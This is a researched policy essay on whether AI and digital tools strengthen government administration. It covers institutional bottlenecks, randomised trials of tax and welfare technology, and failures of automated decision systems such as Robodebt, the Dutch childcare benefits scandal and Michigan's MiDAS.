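The permit example measures how long one applicant waits, but for some government work the number of cases handled matters more. The permit office now spends a tenth as much labour on each case, so the same staff could handle ten times as many, though few towns need that many building permits. A tax agency that could audit ten times as many firms would be much more powerful, even if every audit took as long as it does now. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger for permits, pensions and public works than for surveillance and enforcement.

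### How reasonable rules become rigid

A government would find it hard to cut the other 90 days. Jennifer Pahlka, who worked in the White House on setting up the US Digital Service, argues in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024) that rules become stricter as they pass down a hierarchy, because officials at each layer interpret them in the way that is safest for themselves.

Pahlka's main example is FISMA, a law on the security of federal computer systems. It offers about 300 security measures, and a competent team is supposed to choose the ones that suit its software, but teams routinely have to implement all of them. Several layers of managers must sign off on a launch, and most of them cannot judge which measures matter. Compliance officers know that if something goes wrong, people will ask why the team skipped any measures. One refusal to accept a smaller set is enough to require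 the full list. This can add months or years to a project, and she thinks it makes the software less secure because it takes time away from testing.

Hiring works in a similar way. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, and the team that ran it encouraged him to apply for a job. A human resources officer could not match the programming tools on his résumé to the job description and rejected him. When the team intervened, the department advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years first. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in. An AI system would have understood the résumé, but the office already had strong evidence of his ability. Its procedure existed to protect the choice from criticism by keeping personal judgement out of it.

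Rules about AI go through the same process. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to consult the public, let people opt out and provide a way to appeal. Pahlka points out that the Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and asks how anyone would opt out of that. She also cites a four-year average for the federal consultation process the order alluded to.

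President Trump has since repealed the order and pushed agencies to adopt AI. That should have helped if the order was the main obstacle, but Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that the Department of Government Efficiency may have made adoption harder. Pahlka's essay gives a reason to expect this, which is that ordering an agency to do something does not give it people who know how. She thinks agencies need more of those people and fewer instructions of either kind.

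### Why new technology takes decades to spread

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing an AI method from developing products that use it, deciding to adopt a product, and diffusion, the wider process by which organisations, habits and laws adjust. Invention can be very fast without speeding up the other stages. They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity, but over decades.

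People who argue that institutions limit what AI can change cite electricity as their main precedent. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. An agency that gives its clerks an AI system but keeps the same forms and approvals is in roughly the same position as a factory that adopted electric power without reorganising its work.

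The comparison with the dynamo may understate how quickly AI will have an effect, because AI can map an agency's procedures and draft new ones, while a dynamo could not design a better factory. People would still have to test the new procedures on real applicants, which takes time.

Some of the delay is also useful. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already found. A benefits agency that adopted a tool like this in a month might start relying on it before finding such flaws.

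Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and think institutions need serious reform. They complain that people who identify a bottleneck tend not to ask how to ease it. If clinical trials will delay drugs that AI discovers, for instance, they want to know whether trials could be faster.

### Incentives and political disagreement

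In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) argues that even an agency with excellent AI might not make better decisions. He is replying to the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, who argues that AI could improve how bureaucracies perceive, reason and remember, and could make them easier for outsiders to understand. Broughel objects that the reasons an agency publishes may not be the real reasons for its decisions. If officials' incentives stay the same, he argues, AI will help them write better justifications for what they already wanted to do.

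Broughel's example is how American agencies make regulations. An agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public and must respond to the significant ones, or a court may strike the rule down. He thinks officials mostly settle the substance outside this process. But he also cites a survey of 52 federal programme offices, almost all of which reported that comments had changed the substance of at least some final rules. The process evidently does some good, and AI could damage it. A detailed comment used to show that the sender cared and knew something, because it took time and effort to write. Once anyone can produce one with almost no effort, agencies may start ignoring them all.

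Caputo replies that AI could change the incentives too, since Congress, courts and the public could use it to check an agency's reasoning. This would work best where someone with power over the agency wants to know whether its reasoning is sound. A legislator who approves of a decision has little reason to expose any poor reasoning behind it.

Political disagreement is harder still for AI to remove. In ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, Pahlka says that New Jersey's unemployment insurance has 7,119 pages of active regulations. AI could write a much shorter version, but it could not get that version enacted. She used to believe that showing that a rule was foolish would be enough to get rid of it, but now thinks every foolish rule benefits someone. Legislators also write detailed procedures because they cannot agree on goals. One may want a health programme to keep people out of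 emergency rooms and another may want it to cost less, so they agree on the rules and leave the purpose vague. Some delays are deliberate, and Pahlka gives the example of work requirements for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

In *AI as Social Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

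### AI could shorten the waiting too

Much of the 90 days that the permit example treats as fixed may be time spent waiting for staff in other departments. Suppose the fire and water departments each check 10 files a day and have 360 waiting. A new file waits 36 days, and then takes 4 days because an inspector visits the site. If AI lets each department check 20 files a day while 10 new ones arrive each day, the backlog disappears in 36 days. After that, approval takes only 4 days.

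| What changes | Permit staff | Public notice | Other departments | Appeal period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 100 days |
| Permit staff work ten times faster | 1 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 91 days |
| Other departments also work twice as fast | 1 | 30 | 4 | 20 | 55 days |
| The legislature also halves the notice and appeal periods | 1 | 15 | 4 | 10 | 30 days |

Making the other departments twice as fast saves four times as many days as making the permit office ten times faster, and it requires no new law. So the sceptics cannot count all waiting as an institutional limit. But a site visit still needs an inspector, and the queue could return if AI also led to more applications.

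The notice and appeal periods are different because they give people time. AI could explain the plans to a neighbour in a minute, which might justify a shorter period, but the neighbour may be on holiday or need a week to talk to others in the street.

### Replacing old software cheaply

Old computer systems are one of the usual reasons for slow adoption, and AI has made them much cheaper to rewrite. In 2026 Jarred Sumner moved the roughly 535,000 lines of code in Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into a different programming language. He reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, by Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of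 the work and estimated the AI bill at about $120,000.

When Pahlka went to help California's employment department in 2020, it had been trying to buy a new system for eleven years. None of its 5,000 staff understood how the whole of the old system worked. AI could probably work this out from the code better than any of them, but someone would then have to decide which of the system's oddities were mistakes and which reflected the law.

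Pahlka expects it will take decades for the US government to pay less for software, because its contracts assume that people write the code. Lewis adds that budget rules often prevent agencies from keeping what they save and push them to spend their full budgets. She notes that cloud computing also became cheaper, but governments rarely saved money from it. These are good reasons to doubt that agencies will benefit automatically. They apply much less to an agency that employs its own engineers, because it could rewrite a system without first contracting for the work.

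### Pressure to change the law

Voters may become less patient with delay once they can see that it is unnecessary. A 30-day notice period hardly mattered when staff work took months, but it will be conspicuous when everything else takes a day. AI can also help agencies change the rules. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports on its use in American rulemaking during the Trump administration's drive to deregulate, and on fears that it will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. An agency that uses AI to draft a repeal in an afternoon could still be delayed for a year in court if it cannot explain why it repealed the rule.

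Pahlka hopes for competition between US states. She considers New York's law against changing public servants' jobs because of AI a terrible mistake, and thinks the state may have to reconsider if its neighbours' services become far better. McBride expects similar competition between countries. He says Estonia, Denmark and India already have strong digital foundations for government, while the United States leads in AI but has no clear plan for using it in its bureaucracy. If he is right, institutional limits could determine which countries gain from AI, rather than holding them all back equally.

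Crises have also forced reform. Pahlka doubts that the US Digital Service would have been created without the failed launch of healthcare.gov, the government's health insurance website. But limits on government hold only while somebody can enforce them, and people reforming in a hurry may remove safeguards along with obstacles, which an ambitious leader may prefer.

### Rules that slow only one side

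Some actors can use AI without being held back by slow institutions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They also think decades of accumulating veto points and procedures have weakened American state capacity. So even if the sceptics are right that AI changes little inside government, Vaintrob could also be right that government is falling behind.

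Law can restrain private users too. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point to American rules against practising law without a licence, which may keep people from getting legal help from AI. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists "adversarial dynamics" as another bottleneck they identify. When both sides in a dispute can produce more legal work, neither necessarily gets a better result. An agency could therefore face more and longer appeals.

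### What would show who is right

Researchers could test whether institutions limit what AI can change by measuring the total time from application to decision, or the share of people who get what the law entitles them to. Staff hours saved cannot settle the question, because everyone expects AI to save some. Ideally, a researcher would compare four similar permit offices, one with AI, one with simpler procedures, one with both and one with neither. Sceptics should expect the office with only AI to do little better than the one with neither, and the office with only simpler procedures to do much better. If AI alone halved the total time while the law stayed the same, that would count strongly against their view. If waits grew after applicants got AI, that would support those who expect governments to weaken.

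Pahlka offers two cases that resemble the office with simpler procedures. In 2024 an internal team at the Internal Revenue Service built a free tax-filing tool that it could test and revise quickly, and 90% of the users surveyed rated the tool excellent or above average. The Department of Education relied on traditional contracting for its new student aid form and lost track of 70,000 emails containing proof of parents' income. As far as Pahlka knows, neither project used AI. The contrast suggests that organisation matters a great deal, but she chose the cases, and the tasks were quite different.

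Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better technical design cannot remove limits that lie outside the AI system, so faster AI progress would be a weaker test of their thesis than it might seem. Even with a model a thousand times more capable, the 30-day notice period would still cause a delay, unless the model helped someone to repeal or ignore it. They say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to build its own successors, and *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends it only "unless and until" there is some such discontinuity.

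## Evidence on whether AI and digital tools improve public administration

Researchers have run experiments somewhat like the one with four permit offices, though mostly with tools older and simpler than current AI. They gave some districts, officials or firms a new digital tool, left others with the old procedure, and compared the results. If information is the main thing agencies lack, these tools should have noticeably improved government.

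The studies vary in how well they can show that a tool caused a change. Randomised trials do this best because chance decides who gets the tool, so the groups with and without it should otherwise be similar. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it compares | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Groups that differ only by chance | The result may not hold elsewhere or on a larger scale |
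| Comparison of places with and without the tool | Adopters and non-adopters | Better-run places may adopt first |
| Before and after | The same agency at two dates | Something else may have changed |
| Staff survey | A working day with the tool and an imagined day without it | People misjudge how long work takes |
| Count of uses | Nothing | A tool in use may achieve nothing |

Even a randomised trial says little about state capacity if it measures only the staff time saved.

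### Biometric payments in India

In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, a good deal of the money meant for the poor never reached them. One programme guaranteed every rural household 100 days of paid work a year, and officials could report work nobody had done and keep the wages. The state government then introduced smartcards, with locally hired bank staff checking each recipient's identity biometrically and paying out cash in the village. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) describes a trial that randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to about 19 million people, got the new system.

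After two years, smartcards still handled only about half the payments in the subdistricts that had introduced them. The study compared whole subdistricts, so its results include places where the rollout had stalled. Workers received their wages 6 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Their households earned 24% more from the programme with no increase in government spending on it, because less money went missing before it reached them. The missing share fell by 12.7 percentage points, from about 31% to about 18%. For this programme, the system cost the government about $4 million and reduced losses by an estimated $38.5 million a year.

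The scale of the trial matters because small pilots often give misleading results. Muralidharan and colleagues cite a scheme to monitor nurses in India, which vested interests subverted after the government took it over from a charity. The government of Andhra Pradesh ran the smartcard programme itself from the start.

As well as introducing biometric checks, the state changed which organisations handled the money and paid people closer to home. In villages that had switched to the new system, people without a smartcard got their wages as promptly as people with one, so the reorganisation seems to have made payments faster. But only people with smartcards received more money, which suggests that the biometric checks reduced the fraud. Neither the villages that switched nor the people in them who got cards were chosen at random, so this part of the evidence is weaker than the rest.

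*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* uses randomised and natural experiments to study another Indian reform, which introduced stricter biometric checks in the country's largest social protection programme. Corruption fell there too, but 1.5–2 million people with a valid claim lost their benefits at some point, apparently because of how officials managed the changeover.

### Tablets for tax collectors in Ghana

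Local governments in Ghana collect little property tax, partly because they cannot find the properties. In an average district, only about a quarter of properties have an official address, and one bill gave the location as "Opposite Presec School". *Technology and Tax Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 trial in the municipality of Madina. Each of 56 collectors got about 135 bills and had six weeks to deliver them and collect the money. Half of the collectors, selected at random, also got a tablet with a map of the properties.

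The collectors with tablets delivered 27% more bills and brought in 103% more money. Revenue rose by much more than deliveries did, which suggests that the tablets did more than help collectors find houses. The collectors worked as many hours as before and used the time they saved for return visits, on which they learned something no database contained: which households could afford to pay and were willing to.

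Households in the areas with tablets also reported more bribery, and the increase was concentrated among poorer households. The tablets gave collectors more time to seek bribes as well as to collect money for the municipality.

The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 28 collectors, although a smaller pilot in 2019 found a similar increase of 79%. The effect might also shrink after the six weeks studied. Only 22% of Ghana's local governments had taken any tax defaulter to court in the previous year, and households might become less willing to pay a persistent collector once they realise that court action is unlikely.

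Dzansi and colleagues also surveyed all 216 local governments. The 17% that used such technology collected 78% more tax per person than the rest, after allowing for differences such as population and region. This comparison alone would be weak evidence that the technology raised revenue, because larger and more urban districts with better records were more likely to adopt it. The trial makes it more believable that the technology caused some of the difference.

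### Electronic filing in Tajikistan

Unlike the tablets, which brought officials and taxpayers together more often, electronic filing keeps them apart. Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022), in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, studied 1,498 small and medium-sized firms in Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan, where firms had to queue at the tax office for checks and signatures. They could not require firms to file online, so they offered a random selection training and help with registration. Of these, 93% adopted electronic filing, compared with 60% of the comparison group.

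To estimate the effect of electronic filing itself, researchers divide the difference in results between the two groups by the difference in adoption, here 33 percentage points. Suppose the firms offered help spent an average of 1.6 hours a month less on tax than the comparison group. Firms that switched because of the help would then have saved an average of almost five hours a month (1.6 / 0.33), as long as the help affected firms only by getting them to file online.

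Okunogbe and Pouliquen found that filing online saved firms almost five hours, or about 40% of the time they had spent on tax. Yet the government did not collect significantly more tax on average, because large changes in opposite directions roughly cancelled out. Firms that the tax authority had rated as more likely to evade tax paid twice as much once they filed online, while the others seem to have paid less. Okunogbe and Pouliquen think officials had been helping the evaders reduce their bills. The officials may also have been making the other firms pay their full tax, or even more than they owed, to meet revenue targets.

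Within six months, 22% of the likely evaders had gone back to filing on paper, compared with 9% of the other firms that had been offered help, and the increase in the likely evaders' tax payments faded. Electronic filing was voluntary. Making it compulsory might have kept the extra revenue, though officials who had been helping evaders would have had a reason to oppose that.

### Tills that report to the tax office

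Many governments now require shops to use electronic fiscal devices, tills that send a record of each sale to the tax authority. *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* (Mittra, Siwale and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on these devices and finds very mixed results. Revenue from value-added tax (VAT) rose by 5.4% in Rwanda and by 48% in Ethiopia but did not rise in Kenya or Zambia. Studies of this kind generally compare firms or periods before and after a reform, so other changes may explain some of the differences.

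The devices also achieve little if nobody uses the data. In Uganda, researchers found that buyers and sellers had reported different amounts for their dealings with each other in 79% of monthly comparisons. The tax authority had not noticed, although a simple program could have compared the two figures without AI.

Countries that used the data from electronic invoices may have done much better. In China, the invoices contributed to a 27% rise in VAT revenue. In Peru, they increased the sales that firms reported by more than 5% in the first year and 10–15% by the fourth. An evaluation that stopped after a year would have missed much of that effect.

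### An AI model that found fake firms in Delhi

Delhi's tax department identified fictitious firms but was slow to pursue them. The firms issued fake invoices, which real companies used to claim tax credits they were not entitled to. Mittra and colleagues estimate that this cost the government roughly $300 million a year. Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on several years of tax returns to predict which firms were fake (*Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, 2024). The model used data on who traded with whom and could detect circles of firms that sold to one another. Inspectors' visits confirmed that it was accurate.

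The researchers kept a random group of firms off the inspection list to see what would have happened without inspections. The department did not cancel significantly more registrations among the inspected firms than in this comparison group, and it did not recover significantly more tax. Without the comparison group, the department could have credited the model with every cancellation, including those it would have made anyway.

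Barwahwala and colleagues give two explanations. One is friction in fitting the model into the department's existing systems, including the missing follow-up process. The other is selection bias, which can arise when a model learns from cases that officials caught in the past and so may be best at finding firms they would have caught without it. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* adds that the model learned from stand-ins for fraud that did not quite match what the department could legally act on. Better follow-up alone would not have fixed this mismatch.

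A formula that Mittra and colleagues borrow from the economics of tax evasion shows how accurate flags can fail to produce results. The chance of convicting an evader is the chance of an audit, times the chance that the audit finds the evasion, times the chance that a conviction follows. Suppose AI improves the first two but leaves the staff with more cases than they can handle:

| | Audit | Evasion found | Conviction follows | Overall chance |
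|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5% | 50% | 40% | 1% |
| With AI, and enough staff to follow up | 10% | 80% | 40% | 3.2% |
| With AI, and overloaded staff | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.8% |

In the last row, the department is much better at finding evaders, but evading tax is slightly safer than before. To deter a firm that stood to gain $500, the penalty would have to rise from $50,000 to $62,500.

### Algorithms and tax inspectors

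Tax offices can also use algorithms to decide whom to audit, but inspectors may choose better. In Senegal, inspectors picked half of a year's audits and a simple risk-scoring algorithm picked the other half. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues found in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that officials were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, and that those audits uncovered 47% less evasion. Officials may have skipped audits because they resented the algorithm or because they recognised poor targets. Like the collectors in Ghana, they probably knew things about taxpayers that were not in any file. The algorithm was simple and Senegal's data were poor, so a modern model with better data might have chosen better than the inspectors.

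Algorithms did better elsewhere. In Italy, according to the International Growth Centre, replacing the least productive 10% of audits with ones an algorithm selected raised detected evasion by 38%. In Paraguay, customs officers find fraud in 18% of the shipments they inspect, and early results suggest that a new algorithm could raise this to 73% while cutting full inspections by about 70%. For every 100 inspections they make now, officers would make about 30 and find about 22 frauds instead of 18. Honest importers would also get their goods sooner. But these figures measure detection, and the Delhi trial shows that detecting fraud does not always lead to recovering money.

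Ecuador did recover money from a fraud much like the one in Delhi. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the country's tax authority pursued the clients of fake firms instead of the firms themselves. Within three months the clients had paid $20.6 million in back taxes. A fake firm often has no permanent address and can close and reopen under another name, but its clients are real businesses with something to lose. Pursuing them probably mattered at least as much as any improvement in identifying the fake firms.

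### Time saved by AI assistants

The best-known government trials of AI assistants have mostly asked staff how much time they saved. In late 2024 the UK government gave about 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In a pilot in Pennsylvania, 175 state employees reported saving 95 minutes on each day they used ChatGPT. Neither figure comes from a randomised comparison or measures what the staff produced.

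Britain's Department for Business and Trade observed some staff doing set tasks as part of its Copilot pilot. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster than other staff, but were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive.

These trials used models far weaker than those available in December 2026, so they probably understate what an assistant can do now. But even with faster assistants, the benefit would depend on how officials use the time they save. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, so a benefits office that put all of it into casework could decide about 6% more claims. The collectors in Ghana had a good reason to use the time they saved for more visits, because they earned an 8% commission on what they collected. A salaried clerk doesn't have that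 incentive, and may have to wait for another department before doing more work on a file.

Figures on chatbots for the public have a similar weakness. Mittra and colleagues report that the digital assistant of HMRC, Britain's tax authority, had 5.48 million interactions in a year, 62% of which did not lead to a human adviser. Some of those taxpayers got the answer they needed, but others may have given up. HMRC could test whether the assistant improved tax administration by checking if people who used it later filed more accurate returns than similar people who didn't.

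### Counting uses of AI

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). They designated 445 of these, about 12%, as "high-impact", which roughly means that the AI's output can seriously affect people's rights or safety.

These figures show that agencies have gone well beyond a few experiments, but a count of uses does not measure state capacity. A tool that transcribes one team's meetings counts as one use, and so does a system that screens every claim for a national benefit. The White House has also ordered agencies to adopt AI faster, so the number would probably rise even if the tools did no good. Caputo points out that the government has been cutting its expert staff at the same time. An agency could therefore get worse at its job while its number of AI uses grows.

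Under Lindvall and Teorell's definition of capacity, a better measure for a disability benefit would be how many of the people entitled to it receive it within a month. An inventory like the American one would have listed Delhi's fraud model as a use of AI, although the model did not measurably increase enforcement.

### What the trials imply for the two views

The trials support the view that technology can strengthen governments, and they suggest that institutions don't always need decades to benefit from a new tool. Smartcards greatly reduced theft within two years, and a map on a tablet doubled a tax collector's revenue within six weeks. The tablets did not require a new law or a reorganised tax office, although somebody had to build the map and train the collectors.

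The Delhi trial supports the view that institutions limit what AI can change, since a good model made no clear difference to enforcement. The evidence from Tajikistan does too, because the firms with most to lose could leave the system. Results in Ghana and Delhi may have differed because Ghana's collectors with tablets were already at the taxpayer's door and earned more by acting on what they learned, while a flag in Delhi had no effect until other staff followed it up. This explanation is only a plausible guess, based on a few trials in very different places, but it would help predict where AI will work. It implies that a tool for a caseworker who can approve a claim herself should do more good than one that sends recommendations to another department.

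AI agents might remove some of the administrative obstacles. The Delhi model could only predict which firms were fake, whereas an agent could also open a case for each flagged firm, draft the notice, and remind an official when a deadline passed. A new trial could randomly assign flagged firms to three groups: ordinary procedures, inspections, or inspections with an agent handling the follow-up. If the department recovered far more tax from the third group than from the other two, its main problem would have been a shortage of labour, which AI can relieve. If officials still left the files untouched, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

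Rich countries may gain less than these trials suggest, because they already have reliable addresses, bank payments and wage records. An average local government in Ghana spends about 64 cedis on collectors' salaries for every 100 cedis of tax it collects, whereas the American IRS estimates that it spends about 30 cents to collect $100. A better map would help the IRS very little. In a country like the United States, AI would have to improve harder work, such as judging whether an injured worker can still do her job, and trials of tax collectors or smartcards provide little evidence of how well it would do that.

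## Automated decisions, errors and accountability

In most of those trials, an official still decided how to use the information the new tool supplied. Many agencies have gone further and let software make the decisions. If a programmer misunderstands a rule, the mistake can harm everyone the rule covers, rather than only the people whose files one clerk handles, and nobody in the agency may know any single case well enough to notice.

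### From clerks to system designers

Dutch student grants went through this change early. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes officials who once decided each application largely as they saw fit. They guessed the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave women less money on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. The head of the department might refuse a grant if he saw the student arrive by car.

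The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, so officials had less and less to decide. By the early 1980s they mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. Under a 1986 law, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided alone. Later, students entered their own data, which left staff to answer questions, handle objections and maintain the system.

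In what Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy, the discretion that Lipsky found among front-line officials has moved to the people who turn the law into software. They choose what a vague term means and which databases to connect, and each choice applies to everyone. For example, the designers of the student grant system built in an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that a court later rejected.

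This kind of bureaucracy has advantages. Software doesn't treat people differently because they came by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research that found decisions were legally sounder when an expert system fully supported them. In the same research, most errors occurred when the system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too much. Having a human approve a computer's recommendations may therefore be worse than full automation or no automation.

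By the mid-2010s, computers were making most routine decisions in Dutch agencies. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of 11 million yearly tax returns. The software had grown over so many years that even IT experts could hardly trace the rules in it. Agencies also reused one another's results, so a mistake about someone's income could affect several benefits. In some systems, staff could not delete a withdrawn decision and could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

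### Which tasks suit automation

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) define "artificial discretion" as the use of AI to support or replace an official's discretion. They recommend automating tasks that need little discretion, such as issuing parking tickets. When a task is less structured, data are scarce, or people disagree about what counts as success, they recommend using AI only to support a human decision.

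Young and colleagues would judge each use of automation by its effectiveness, efficiency, fairness, manageability and political acceptability. Software is more efficient than people at any task it can do, however much discretion the task needs, so an agency that looks mainly at cost will automate too much. They also warn that software is so easy to expand that governments may attempt overambitious schemes.

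But the amount of discretion involved is not a sufficient guide. The central step in one of the worst failures of automated government was dividing a number by 26, which takes no discretion.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's government set up a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator, APRA. The scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the average with what the person had reported. But the benefits depended on what people actually earned each fortnight.

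Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns. She reports everything correctly and stops claiming when she starts work.

| | Actual pay per fortnight | Averaged pay | Correct benefit | Benefit according to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$600 | A$100 |
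| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | not claimed |

Averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights, a debt of A$6,500, although she owes nothing. The method works only for people with steady incomes, and many people on benefits have irregular work. To prove she owes nothing, she might need payslips from years before. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that some people could not respond because of disability or distress, and that file markers meant to protect vulnerable people often lapsed.

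Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reports. A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, much of it in refunds and cancelled debts, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

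Many people could have stopped Robodebt. Officials ignored advice that it might be illegal. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but it did not publish those decisions, and each settled only one person's case. The department did not appeal to a court that could have settled the question for everyone. Several oversight bodies looked into the scheme without ending it, and the royal commission criticised the Ombudsman's office. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

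### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority later found this use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory.

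The model only selected people for checks. The worst harm came from how the authority then treated them. The authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back if parents had left a signature off a form or slightly underpaid their own share of the fees. A family that had received €10,000 and underpaid its share by €100 could owe the full €10,000.

An early official estimate put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the government later recognised many more. In 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of them, but her superiors did not act on this. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed legislators and judges as well as ministers and officials. The cabinet resigned the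 next month. The government offered each wronged parent at least €30,000, and the total cost has reached billions of euros.

### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' statements with employers' records. When the two differed, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud without human involvement. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks of the quarter, the same mistake as in Robodebt. It also sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as a sign of guilt.

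The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, so someone accused of taking US$1,000 too much could owe US$5,000 in all, plus interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in two years. The state reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. If the agency had checked ten of them at random, it would probably have found about nine errors. The agency stopped making automatic findings in 2015 and refunded about US$21 million. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another US$20 million to settle a lawsuit.

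### Whether capable models would do better

These systems were simple. Agencies in Australia and Michigan treated a mismatch between two records as proof of debt or fraud, largely because investigating each mismatch would have taken a lot of labour. An AI agent could do much of that work. It could request payslips from an employer, find that a claimant had started a job in July, and explain to her what evidence would settle the matter. A current model would also recognise that a yearly average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. If agencies used AI to investigate before accusing people, they would probably make far fewer such mistakes.

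But Australian officials had already heard that averaging was unreliable, and they carried on. An agency that wants to recover the most money can tell an AI agent to assume the worst about missing payslips, and the agent's letters will be more persuasive than Robodebt's. A better model would not have helped the Dutch parents much either, since it would have applied the all-or-nothing rule more consistently. It could also discriminate without a citizenship field by inferring citizenship from names and addresses.

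Mistakes by a capable model might be harder to prove. Once lawyers understood Robodebt's formula, they could show on a single page why it was wrong. A model that assesses a whole medical file provides no such formula to check, only written reasons that may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Using a single model for both claims and appeals also makes appeals less useful. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 2% of a million claims, or 20,000, and all of those people appeal. If a second reviewer makes mistakes at the same rate but independently of the first, only 400 of them lose again. If the reviewer is another copy of the same model, most of the 20,000 may lose again. Human officials' mistakes are not fully independent, because a confusing file can mislead anyone, but officials differ in experience and sympathy, so a second one may decide differently. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic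 discretion*, compares AI systems to indifferent bureaucrats and worries that they make an agency's moral attitudes too uniform.

An agency's AI may work badly even if it causes few public scandals. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds fewer publicly recorded AI failures in those whose states are more capable and more digital. These states may have fewer failures, but Niu suspects they are also better at resolving failures internally before the public hears about them. That helps the people whose cases they fix but may leave a bad system running.

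Capable models would probably reduce errors in agencies that want to find their mistakes, but could make them worse in agencies that don't. This makes it more important that outsiders can check their decisions.

### DOGE's use of AI

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) tried to introduce AI quickly across the American government. One of its engineers wrote a program that used a language model to identify Department of Veterans Affairs contracts the government could cancel. ProPublica found that the program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at US$34 million each, although some were worth as little as US$35,000. The model was much more advanced than MiDAS, but the engineer had given it too little information and nobody had checked the results properly.

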